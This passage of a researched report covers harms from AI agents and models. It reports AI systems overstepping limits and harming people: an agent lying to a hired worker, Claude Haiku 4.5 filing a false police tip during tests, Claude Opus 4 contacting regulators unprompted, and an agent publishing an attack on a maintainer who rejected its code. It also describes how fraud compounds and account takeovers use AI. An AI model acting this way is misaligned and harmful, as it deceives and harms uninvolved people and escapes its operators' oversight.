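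Specialised services could have solved the CAPTCHA more cheaply and without the lie. They had long been selling solutions, for as little as a dollar per thousand according to research that Mehta and Deshkumar cite. Deception matters more when the person would refuse if they knew the truth. The open-source maintainer in AISI's tests was in that position, but refused anyway. Fraud victims who make a payment themselves are also in that position, and deception does far more damage in their case.

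Finding, contacting and paying a worker is much easier for software now than in 2023. An agent connected to RentAHuman can do all three without a researcher at the keyboard. Adi's ten messages to Rogers show how easily software can keep pressuring someone, though in his case they only put him off.

### A false tip to the police

An agent can also reach people through an institution, by giving its staff a reason to act. Something like this nearly happened in Philadelphia on 18 July 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved killing through a police website. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* calls it the first known case of its kind.

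Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then performed them. On this page, it filled in the tip form and wrote that it remembered "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, they did not forbid submitting forms.

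No person had asked for a false tip, so this was an undirected action. It may not have been an attempt to deceive, since Anthropic thinks, based on the model's written record, that the model was producing example content. The company says its view may change. The police would have received the same words either way, so the model's intent would have made little difference to them.

A spam filter caught the tip, so it never reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The department had not known about it until then, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

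The police have not explained why the filter treated the tip as spam, so we don't know whether it would stop a similar one. Human review was a better safeguard. The department says that people normally review tips before passing them on, according to UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*. A reviewer could have noticed that the message asked the police to get in touch but gave no name or contact details.

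How much harm a false report does depends heavily on how staff respond to it. If they check it first, they mostly lose time, but if they act on it at once, they may harm someone else, such as an innocent person who happens to match a description. Vague tips are hard to disprove, however, and an agent can produce reports much faster than staff can investigate them, so an institution that checks every report properly may fall behind.

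Sometimes a very simple check is enough to stop a request. Anthropic's agents also sent 20 visa applications through a public form on the US State Department's website, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The department didn't process them because they were all incomplete. Catching false information in a complete application would have required a closer look.

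Reports that seem well supported may be harder for staff to handle. In a 2025 test, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional drug company, where it came across signs of manipulated clinical trial data. Its instructions were vague, but it wrote to two federal regulators and a newsroom and enclosed detailed documentation, as The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* describes. The testers had written the fraud into the scenario. If a model misread a real company's records, it could send an equally detailed report about a fraud that never took place, and the regulator would have to investigate to find that out.

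### When does splitting up a job work?

An agent could divide a harmful job among several people so that each of them sees only a harmless part. Criminals have long divided work this way, and so do ordinary businesses, where someone who makes valves may not know what they are for. Mehta and Deshkumar argue that sites like RentAHuman make this easier, because a worker sees the instructions for one task but not the aim behind it. A person who phones an office with a list of questions might believe the call is routine research, when the answers will help someone commit fraud. Mehta and Deshkumar present this as a scenario. They found listings for separate tasks, but no case in which someone had combined such tasks to cause harm.

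Such a plan is most likely to work when each part looks ordinary, no part has to happen at an exact time, and the organiser can check the results remotely. People will do harmless things without being told why. A client on RentAHuman offered €9 to anyone who would walk slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. Someone did, and Pérez Colomé found no explanation of its purpose.

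Keeping every part harmless is much harder. The damage has to happen somewhere, and the person closest to it will often notice something odd. One client on the site wanted a worker to take another person's place in job interviews and daily meetings, with "discretion and confidentiality at all times". Nobody could take that job innocently, yet a related listing from the same client drew 72 applications. A fraudster may not need unwitting helpers if enough people are willing to ignore signs of fraud. But applying is easy, and we don't know how many of the applicants would have gone through with it.

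Cost alone is unlikely to stop such a plan. Ten workers at the median price of $25 would cost $250, or $295 with the site's 18 per cent commission, which is little to someone who expects to steal thousands. Unreliable workers are a bigger obstacle. If each of ten people has a 90 per cent chance of doing their part properly and on time, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35 per cent. At 70 per cent each, it falls below 3 per cent. These figures assume that the failures are unrelated and that nobody gets a second try. An agent can hire a replacement, but that takes time and adds another person who knows something about the plan.

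The evidence so far suggests that 90 per cent is too high. Teletica reports that in February an offer of $40 to collect a package in San Francisco stayed open for days. Rogers couldn't get hold of his flyers. Such delays may not matter to a plan that can wait, but they would probably ruin one that needs several people in place on the same afternoon.

Using more helpers also makes it more likely that one of them becomes suspicious. The TaskRabbit worker asked a question and accepted the answer, but Rogers didn't deliver the flowers. The organiser can't tell which kind of person it has hired, and a single call to the police or the intended victim may end the plan.

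Software cannot directly verify that a worker has done the job, so the client has to ask for proof, which can later serve as evidence. YeckehZaare found that 37 per cent of the listings in May required a photo and 31 per cent required something that identified the worker. The site also has the accounts, messages and payment history. These records make it easier to find out afterwards who did what, provided someone realises that the separate jobs were connected.

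Workers can't be expected to notice a pattern, since each of them sees only one task. The site can see everything an account has posted, so it is in the best position to notice one, but Mehta and Deshkumar found no sign of moderation in its first weeks. They want the site to label automated clients correctly and to require a person's approval for risky listings. Approval would help most where the tasks are few and the possible damage is great, as when someone is hired to help in a laboratory. It would help less against someone buying a thousand fake followers, because no one would carefully review a thousand one-dollar jobs.

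## Can AI-made falsehoods ruin a reputation, and can it be restored?

A person can lose a job, a customer or a friend when others believe a falsehood about them. An AI agent with a website can publish such a falsehood without hiring or tricking anyone. Readers take part in the harm, because a reputation consists of what other people think, and a customer who cancels an order over something she read helps cause the loss. But no one has to approve the text before she sees it.

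### An agent attacks a programmer

In February 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Shambaugh had rejected a small change the agent submitted to make matplotlib faster. The agent, known as MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that lets people run agents on their own computers.

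According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainers rejected the change because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions, which volunteers have limited time to review. They had also set this task aside for beginners, and Shambaugh had spent longer preparing it than he would have spent writing the code himself. They later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would have rejected the change anyway.

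The agent replied on the project's public page with a link to a 1,100-word post on its own blog, which accused Shambaugh of gatekeeping. "Judge the code, not the coder," it wrote in the comment, reproduced in Willison (2026), adding that his prejudice was hurting matplotlib. It had researched Shambaugh before writing but got some facts wrong. It later published an apology but left the attack online.

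About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, though this is a rough figure because he had no systematic sample. These comments appeared mostly where someone had linked directly to the agent's post, and less where people had read Shambaugh's account or the original discussion. Still, a fair number of strangers seem to have sided with the agent against a volunteer after reading only the agent's version.

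### Did a person order the attack?

The agent's activity record shows that software did the writing. Shambaugh found that the agent was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that it published the attack eight hours in. The research and writing were also too fast for a person working by hand. A person could still have typed one instruction and left the rest to the agent. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well write such an attack by itself, but pointed out that its owner could just as easily have prompted it.

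The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the agent a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The aim was to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. In the statement Shambaugh published, the operator says they told the agent to keep a blog and usually answered its questions about comments with "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it was published. When complaints arrived, the operator told the agent to act more professionally, but let it run for six days after the attack and did not explain why.

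The operator also released the file of plain-English instructions that set the agent's personality. It included a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructions not to stand down when it was right and not to be an asshole. It contained no instruction to attack anyone. OpenClaw lets agents edit this file, and the operator didn't know when the line about standing down was added, so the agent may have written it.

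All of this comes from an unidentified person with an obvious interest in looking careless rather than malicious. The file could be invented, and the operator could have sent the agent messages at any point in the 59 hours. There may also have been a financial motive, since someone launched a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading widely, though Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists probably did that. He estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that an operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a person only pretended to be an agent.

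These are one man's guesses, but they fit the evidence and make it probable that the agent acted without direction. Shambaugh himself thinks it matters less than people suppose whether the agent was directed, because if it was, anyone can order such an attack cheaply and without being traced. He is right about the danger to future victims, but for prevention it matters a good deal who could have stopped this attack. The operator could have read each post before publication, but had told the agent not to ask.

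### How the report of the attack went wrong

On 13 February, in an article about the attack, the technology site Ars Technica printed quotations that Shambaugh had never written. According to the reporter's explanation in TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*, he was ill in bed and used an AI tool to pull quotations from Shambaugh's blog, but the tool refused because the post discussed harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, ended up with paraphrases, and printed them as Shambaugh's words without checking them against the blog.

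Ars Technica retracted the article two days later, and the reporter lost his job. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) called the fabricated quotations a serious failure of the site's standards. The invented sentences did Shambaugh little direct damage, since they resembled what he had argued. But he reports that some readers took the first, vaguer withdrawal notice to mean that the story of the attack was untrue. He asked the site to restore the article and state exactly what had been wrong with it.

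A person did stand between the software and the public in this case, and he could have caught the mistake in a few minutes. His error also shows how one machine-made text can become source material for another, which Shambaugh had worried about in his first post (jmason.ie, 2026). A human who finds the attack might ask Shambaugh about it or look up the original discussion, but an AI agent that searches his name, perhaps for an employer, might do neither.

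Shambaugh was unusually well prepared. He already knew the author was an agent, had removed his personal details from data brokers' lists, and could spend hours that day writing a reply. He still lost much of his privacy by speaking out, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM hero at the front lines of the AI revolution*.

### False text, false evidence and sexual images

A sceptical reader could ask for proof of the claims in the agent's post, whereas a deepfake seems to supply the proof itself. In January 2024 people shared a recording in which the principal of a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, appeared to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He received threats and stayed away from the school during the investigation. In April the police concluded that the school's athletic director had made the recording with AI.

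Fake evidence is not always more convincing than a plain lie. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media*, showed Americans an invented political scandal in different formats. The fake video deceived people no more often than the same falsehood in text or audio. But the scandal was about a well-known politician, and most people already have an opinion of such a person. A school principal lacks that protection because most people who hear the recording know nothing else about him.

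Sexual deepfakes harm the person shown even if nobody is deceived. If a girl's classmates pass round a fake nude image of her, it helps her little that they all agree it is fake, because they have still seen it and she knows they have. A false criminal record stops doing harm if everyone learns the truth, but a sexual deepfake keeps humiliating its victim for as long as people can see it.

The available counts are high, though they measure different things:

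- The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and reports child sexual abuse images, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, compared with 13 in 2024. These are only the videos its analysts found, but better searching can hardly explain so large a rise.
- UNICEF, the UN children's agency, estimated in February 2026 that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. The estimate rests on what children told interviewers, so it misses those who don't know or didn't say.
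- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok, the AI model built into the social network X, produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days around New Year 2026. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

The Grok figure is extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, and it counts pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as well as more explicit ones. The group also had a history of conflict with X, which sued it in 2023 over earlier research. But anyone on the site could see users asking Grok to undress people in photographs that others had posted, and Grok posting the results as public replies. The British regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations in January 2026.

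Users requested these images, so Grok was not acting without human direction, but nobody reviewed the pictures before Grok posted them. Ten years earlier, someone making such images would have needed editing skills and a good deal of time for each victim.

### What do victims have to prove in court?

In the United States, a person who sues for defamation generally has to show that a false statement of fact about them reached someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement harmed them. Public figures must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. These tests of fault are hard to apply when a model generated the statement and no employee of the company read it.

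Mark Walters, a radio host, lost the first important case when a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it generated a false claim that Walters stood accused of embezzling from a gun-rights organisation. According to Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*, the court found that OpenAI had not been negligent and that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors. Walters testified that he had suffered no actual damage. Bensinger's *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?* reports that the journalist had distrusted the claim and quickly found it to be false.

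*Walters* was an easy case for the defence because nobody had believed the falsehood. Other claimants say that people did believe what they read, and several are suing over AI Overviews, the summaries that Google generates above its search results. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that customers began cancelling contracts with Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, late in 2024 after reading on Google that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales. There had been no such lawsuit, and the company sued Google in March 2025. It says it lost contracts worth hundreds of thousands of dollars and wants the false statements taken down, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Solar firm sues Google over AI-generated false claims* (2025).

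The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert after members of the public read false claims in a Google AI Overview that he had committed sex offences and complained to the host, the Sipekne'katik First Nation. He is seeking $1.5 million from Google and describes a "tangible fear" of going on stage, according to The Daily Beast's *Fiddler Sues Google After A.I. Wrongly Calls Him a Sex Offender*. The host later apologised to him, as Happy Mag's *Google AI wrongly claimed a Canadian fiddler was a sex offender* reports. That repaired his reputation with that host, but he can't easily find out who else read the summary and never booked him.

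The American activist Robby Starbuck has sued Meta and then Google. Meta's chatbot had falsely placed him at the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. They settled in August 2025, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. His suit against Google is over invented accusations of rape, assault and other crimes. In July 2026 a Delaware judge, Meghan Adams, refused to dismiss it. *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) explains that this decides little, because at that stage a Delaware court asks only whether the claims could conceivably be true. Adams did reject outright Google's argument that Starbuck must prove a reader believed the statements, which Delaware law does not require. She left the effect of Google's warnings for later.

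Part of Starbuck's evidence comes from the chatbot itself, which generated a statement that it had given falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users. According to Claims Journal (2026), he also says he learned from it that Google had deliberately built in a bias against him. This is his "sensational" route to proving actual malice, the subject of Calvert's *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (2026). Google replies that Starbuck can't call the chatbot a habitual fabricator and then rely on its output. Google is very probably right on the facts, because a model can invent a user count as easily as a criminal record. Adams ruled only that she could not exclude the possibility that Starbuck was right before the two sides had exchanged evidence.

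A claimant who warned the company can use that warning as more ordinary evidence of fault. James Keene once served 17 months for a marijuana offence alongside a suspected serial killer, and a television series told their story. Google's AI Overviews falsely described him as serving life for murdering three women, perhaps because it mixed up the two prisoners. He says he alerted Google repeatedly. In September 2026 a federal court in Illinois accepted two of Google's arguments for dismissal, rejected two others and let him amend his complaint, according to World Journal's *男遭谷歌AI稱殺害3女 法院准告誹謗*. He amended it on 14 October, alleging that false statements kept appearing until late September, as Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports. If he can prove this, Google will struggle to call the error an unforeseeable accident.

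A German court has gone further than any of these American ones. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court held Google directly liable for AI Overviews that linked two publishers to scams. Google had argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges disagreed and treated the overview as a statement in its own right, according to Connor, writing for the broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each breach, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. But the ruling is a temporary injunction (UTS, 2026), and Google has said it will appeal.

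The Munich judges seem to me to have the more realistic view of readers. → see below

### Can victims get the material taken down?

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that fail to comply.

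The victim still has to find the image first and report it to each platform that hosts it. Forty-eight hours is a short deadline for a company, but a whole class at school can see a picture in a morning. Platforms have to look only for identical copies, so the rule does little about a new fake made from the same photo. It also doesn't remove files that people have already saved to their phones.

The Act doesn't help Shambaugh, Keene or Wolf River, because it covers only intimate images. Google's system composes a new AI Overview for each search, so there is no stored page to delete. In the Munich case, the publishers sent Google a formal legal warning, but a search on 10 February 2026 still returned an answer similar in substance to the earlier ones, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. To obey an order against such a claim, a company has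 to stop its system from generating the claim in any wording, which is harder than taking down a page.

### How far does a correction undo a belief?

Even after a falsehood is completely removed, it can still influence people who have already read it. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied the continued influence effect, in which people go on using information after they learn that it is false. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), Johnson and Seifert gave participants a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many participants remembered the correction but still brought up the paint and gas when explaining features of the fire.

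Two reviews of such experiments disagree widely about the size of the effect. Both compare people who saw a falsehood and its correction with people who never saw the falsehood. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies and found a correlation of 0.05. At that level, the average corrected reader would be more influenced than roughly 54 per cent of people who had never seen the falsehood, where 50 per cent would mean no lasting effect. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) found differences of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations, which would put the same reader above roughly 77 to 86 per cent. The reviews used different sets of experiments, and no single figure will suit every case.

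The circumstances of a correction probably matter more than the average effect of corrections. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work less well when the falsehood came from a credible source, when people had seen it several times, or when the correction came late. A false AI Overview can meet all three conditions. *Large Libel Models Strike Again* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports the case of Murray, a Utah man who is suing over invented sex-crime allegations and says in his complaint that people disbelieved his denials because of what Google had shown them. Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections work better when the original source makes them, so a notice from Google would probably help Murray more than anything he can say himself.

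Some damage may remain even when people fully accept a correction. In *Belief Echoes* (2016), Thorson gave participants a false and damaging report about a political candidate and corrected it at once. They accepted that it was false but still liked the candidate less. Wolf River may have a similar problem. Its founder told Bensinger that customers who see such a red flag are almost impossible to win back. A customer can believe that the lawsuit never existed and still prefer a company she has never had to wonder about.

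### Does general distrust protect victims?

If anyone can fake anything, people may stop believing what they see, and false accusations would lose much of their force. There is some truth to this. Walters suffered no damage because the journalist knew not to trust ChatGPT. A person shown in a fake video can now say it is fake, and most people will at least understand that it could be.

A guilty person can also claim that real evidence is fake, an advantage that the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named the "liar's dividend". Tesla's lawyers tried something like it in 2023, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, when they argued that recorded statements by Elon Musk might be deepfakes. The judge rejected the argument.

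In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) tested whether politicians can win back voters by calling a scandal misinformation. In five experiments, they showed more than 15,000 American adults reports of politicians' scandals, some followed by such a claim. The claim won back some support when the scandal appeared in text but made little difference when people saw a video.

Text is also where victims most need to be believed, since Murray, Keene and Wolf River are all fighting written claims. General distrust helps them less than it helps a liar. A politician who took a bribe gains if voters are unsure, but a man falsely called a sex offender needs his neighbours to be sure that he isn't one. The principal in Baltimore County could say from the first day that the recording was fake, but police took about three months to establish that he was right. The video experiments took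 place before convincing AI video was cheap and common, so viewers may now be readier to accept the excuse for video too.

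## How do AI-aided fraud and account takeover work, and what do victims get back?

A fake video meeting cost Arup, a British engineering firm, about $25 million. In January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the firm's chief financial officer and asked for a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake. The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

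According to the Hong Kong police, the fraudsters built the fakes from publicly available video. They seem to have prepared the footage in advance, so the figures on the screen gave instructions without holding a real conversation. The fraudsters didn't need to break into Arup's systems. AI generated the faces and voices, and as far as anyone knows, people carried out the rest of the fraud.

AI-aided fraud has five stages: choosing a target, making contact, building trust, obtaining a payment and moving the money out of reach. AI can now do much of the work in the first three stages, but people still do most of the work in the last two.

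### Choosing, contacting and winning over a victim

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail who does what inside a large fraud operation. The researchers studied romance-baiting, in which a fraudster befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then steers them towards a fake investment website. Between 2022 and 2025, they interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them human trafficking survivors whom the compounds had forced to work. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

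Workers in these compounds start with a very large number of people and quickly narrow them down. In the first few conversations, they have to find out each person's name, age, job, family background and investment experience, and the team then decides whether to continue. They drop people who have little money, reply rarely or keep expressing doubts. A language model can easily do this sorting because it only requires asking friendly questions and classifying the answers. At this stage, the Arup fraudsters instead had to find someone who could make large payments and footage of that person's superiors.

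Contacting potential victims was cheap even before AI. Some scam compounds now use language models to vary their opening messages, but only a minority of the insiders interviewed since mid-2024 described this. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes a similar use in investment fraud, where AI lets criminals quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each prospective victim.

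AI has changed the trust-building stage more. All 34 insiders interviewed since mid-2024 said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish their messages, draft replies from the chat history, and write in languages they didn't speak, such as Arabic, Portuguese or Italian. Brief video calls with a swapped face were also routine. But a worker still copied text back and forth by hand, and Gressel and colleagues had no reports of a compound that had automated this whole stage.

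Insiders said that forced labour was still cheaper than paying for access to AI models. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent of the staff worked on making contact and building trust, so AI could replace most of the workforce if its price fell. The researchers' view that full automation is inevitable seems too strong, because the same insiders insisted that the final stage was too important to leave to software. Automation of the earlier stages is plausible, though, and a syndicate without a building full of captives would also be harder for the police to raid.

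### Can AI win trust better than a person?

Gressel and colleagues tested this in a week-long experiment. They recruited volunteers from a university community and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each participant exchanged text messages with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants learned only afterwards that one partner was an AI. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on real scam manuals but limited to friendly, non-romantic conversation. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

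Of the 22 people who finished, 46 per cent installed the app the AI recommended and 18 per cent installed the one the human recommended. On average across standard questionnaires, they rated the AI as more trustworthy (p = 0.007; chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a hundred times). They sent the AI most of their messages, and one participant called it "a very good listener".

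The result on trust is firmer than the result on obedience. With 22 participants, the obedience percentages correspond to ten people who installed the AI's app and four who installed the other one. If all four also installed the AI's app, chance alone would produce such a gap about 3 per cent of the time, and if none did, about 18 per cent of the time. The two apps were also different, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some people may have had more use for one of them.

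The experiment shows that a model from early 2025 could keep up a false friendship for a week and then get a favour, which is most of what the workers in the first three stages do. It doesn't show that AI is better at fraud than a professional criminal, because the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their regular duties. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers have months of practice and much stronger reasons to succeed. Installing a free app is also a much smaller favour than sending someone your savings.

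### The victim who pays

Once the victim trusts the fraudster, the payment is the best remaining chance to stop the fraud. The Arup employee made 15 payments, each of which was such a chance. Fraudsters know this, and in the compounds ordinary workers hand a trusting victim over to a senior specialist for the financial stage. Gressel and colleagues say this stage requires improvisation and close attention to the victim's reactions, and that a mistake can waste weeks of preparation. The specialist typically lets the victim make a small profit and withdraw it, then presses for much larger sums.

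Victims can't be expected to act as a safeguard, since the fraud works by disabling their judgement. The FBI's Operation Level Up looks for people who are currently losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud and warns them. It notified 3,780 victims in 2025, and 78 per cent of them had not known they were being cheated. One man was about to cash out $750,000 of his retirement savings, and a woman was going to sell her house and invest $500,000.

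Those two were stopped by someone outside the conversation. A company can build in a similar check by requiring a second employee to call a known number before approving large payments. This works best if the second employee hasn't been on the same call, since a colleague who joined the Arup meeting would have seen the same convincing faces.

### The person who moves the money

Fraudsters need money mules to move stolen money where the victim's bank can't recover it. A mule may be a criminal, a person who rents out an account without asking why, or another victim.

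The FBI describes a case of the last kind. In March 2025, an elderly person in Missouri who was buying a property received an email, apparently from the title company, with instructions for a payment of more than $1.3 million. The money went to the account of another victim, who was caught in an overpayment scam, in which a fraudster sends someone money and tells them to forward part of it. The account owner had been told to send $1 million to Hong Kong. The account had already received money from other victims.

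A month later, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to that account. The receiving bank, which had frozen the account after the first case, asked the sending bank to confirm the payment instructions. They turned out to be false, and the sending bank recalled the payment. Because several frauds used the same unwitting mule, investigators who caught one could stop another.

The need for money mules limits how many more frauds a criminal can run with AI. A model can hold a thousand conversations at once, but the criminal still needs accounts to receive the money. The FBI reports that a single account takeover can involve 50 or more transfers to different accounts at several banks at the same time. Any of the account owners could ask a question, and any of the banks could notice something odd.

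Some frauds need a person to collect valuables from the victim. In about 725 complaints in 2025, fraudsters had sent couriers to collect cash, gold or other precious metals. Losses totaled $311.8 million, or roughly $430,000 per complaint. An AI agent could hire such a courier in the ways described earlier, but the courier would still meet the victim in person.

Cryptocurrency removes part of this bottleneck. Software can create a digital wallet, an address that can receive funds, without a bank or an identity check, so the first transfer needs no mule. Complaints that mentioned cryptocurrency accounted for 84 per cent of the $8.6 billion that people reported losing to investment fraud in 2025. The share was under 3 per cent for fraud by false business emails, the type that hit Arup, probably because a company that pays its suppliers by bank transfer would find a request for cryptocurrency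 strange. Criminals who want ordinary money usually still have to convert their cryptocurrency through an exchange or a broker, and the compounds keep people for that work too.

### What do the FBI's figures show about AI?

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. Its annual report included a section on AI for the first time. IC3 counted 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI (2.2 per cent of the total), with losses of $893 million (4.3 per cent).

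The average loss was about $20,700 for all complaints and $39,900 for those that mentioned AI. This gap may not be due to AI, because the two groups contain different mixtures of crimes. Investment fraud, by far the most expensive common type, made up 19 per cent of the AI complaints and only 7 per cent of all complaints.

| | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, investment fraud | $118,500 | $145,100 |
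| Average loss, everything else | $13,100 | $14,500 |
| Average loss overall | $20,700 | $39,900 |

Within each row the gap is fairly small. If the AI complaints had the same average losses as complaints in general, and differed only in how many were about investments, their average would be about $33,600. The mixture therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the difference. (The crime types that the FBI lists add up to only about three-quarters of all complaints and six-tenths of the AI ones, so the true shares of investment fraud may be higher.)

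The remaining third doesn't measure the effect of AI either. The FBI applies the label to any complaint that mentions AI. This could include someone who encountered a deepfake, but also someone who put money into a fake "AI trading" scheme run entirely by people. A victim who spent a month writing to a chatbot without suspecting it would not mention AI. Even when a criminal did use AI, the same fraud might have succeeded without it.

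SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling". That is probably right about fraud in which AI played some part, given how many insiders described using ChatGPT every day. It may be wrong about losses that AI caused, since nobody knows how much the same criminals would have stolen without it. The gap between $632 million in AI-linked investment losses and over $8 billion in all investment losses shows only that most complaints don't mention AI. The FBI infers too much when it says the gap demonstrates that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved.

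In 2025, American businesses and individuals reported 135 cases of business email fraud with a reference to AI, with losses totaling $30.3 million. Arup lost almost as much in one fraud. Deepfake meetings like the one used against Arup may be underreported, but they do not yet account for most of the money lost.

The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, estimates that Americans lose $148 billion a year to scams, about 7.1 times the FBI's total. The estimate covers all scams, with or without AI. The gap would make sense if victims reported one case in seven. That rate is believable, since in a US Justice Department survey about fraud in 2017, some 14 per cent of victims said the police had been told.

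But the share of victims who report fraud can differ from the share of losses that gets reported. Suppose ten people lose $1,000 each and an eleventh loses $100,000. If the eleventh and one of the others report it, officials see $101,000 of the $110,000 stolen. Since two of the eleven victims reported, scaling up by victims would multiply the reported losses by 5.5 and give about $555,000, five times the real loss. People probably report large losses more often than small ones, which would make $148 billion too high.

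The reported total could also be too low, because many people who tell their local police never file a complaint with IC3. Some of those who lose the most keep quiet out of shame or don't yet know they have been defrauded, like most of the people the FBI warned. The true total is very likely well above $20.9 billion, but the evidence is too uncertain to say whether it is two or ten times as high.

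### How does account takeover differ?

In an account takeover, the criminal makes the payment instead of persuading the owner to make it. A person can lose control of an account because they reused a password that another site leaked, because malware copied their login, or because someone posing as the bank's support staff talked them into giving up a security code. The FBI recorded about 4,700 complaints in 2025, with losses of $359.7 million, or roughly $76,500 per complaint.

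An account is often more useful to an attacker for the access it gives to other accounts and people than for its contents. Many services let people reset a forgotten password by email, so whoever controls the email account can take over accounts on those services. Friends and colleagues also trust messages from a familiar account, so an attacker can use one victim's account to reach the next victim. Companies have the same problem on a larger scale, because one supplier may have access to many customers' systems.

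Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who broke into a software provider and used its access to extract data belonging to about 200 customer organisations. The same operation then took about 34 hours to collect login tokens, which let a computer stay signed in without a password, for more than 40 companies. AI agents did nearly all of the work. Anthropic stresses that it chose its most notable cases, so they don't represent ordinary misuse, but they suggest that an intruder with AI can exploit a stolen login faster than most victims would notice the theft.

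Some takeovers leave hardly any trace. In another of Anthropic's cases, a group with suspected links to Russian intelligence connected its own software to people's WhatsApp accounts as an additional device. It turned off read receipts so that the owners would not notice, and exported their conversations. Its targets included at least two former high-level Ukrainian officials. The group did not need to trick anyone into sending money, and the victims could keep using their accounts as usual.

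People still took part in these operations. Anthropic found that they generally set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen, but a review after the theft cannot prevent it.

Who bears the loss depends partly on whether the criminal or the victim made the payment. American law generally limits consumers' liability for electronic transfers they didn't authorise, provided they report them promptly, so someone whose account was taken over may get the money back from the bank. The law gives much weaker protection to people who were deceived into making the payment themselves, and they may not get their money back.

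### The breach of Mexican government agencies

The largest known theft of personal records aided by a commercial AI model seems to have taken place in Mexico. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the security company Gambit reported that an unknown person used Claude to attack federal and state bodies, beginning in December 2025. The 150 gigabytes of stolen data included documents related to 195 million taxpayer records, as well as voter records, civil registry files and government employees' login details.

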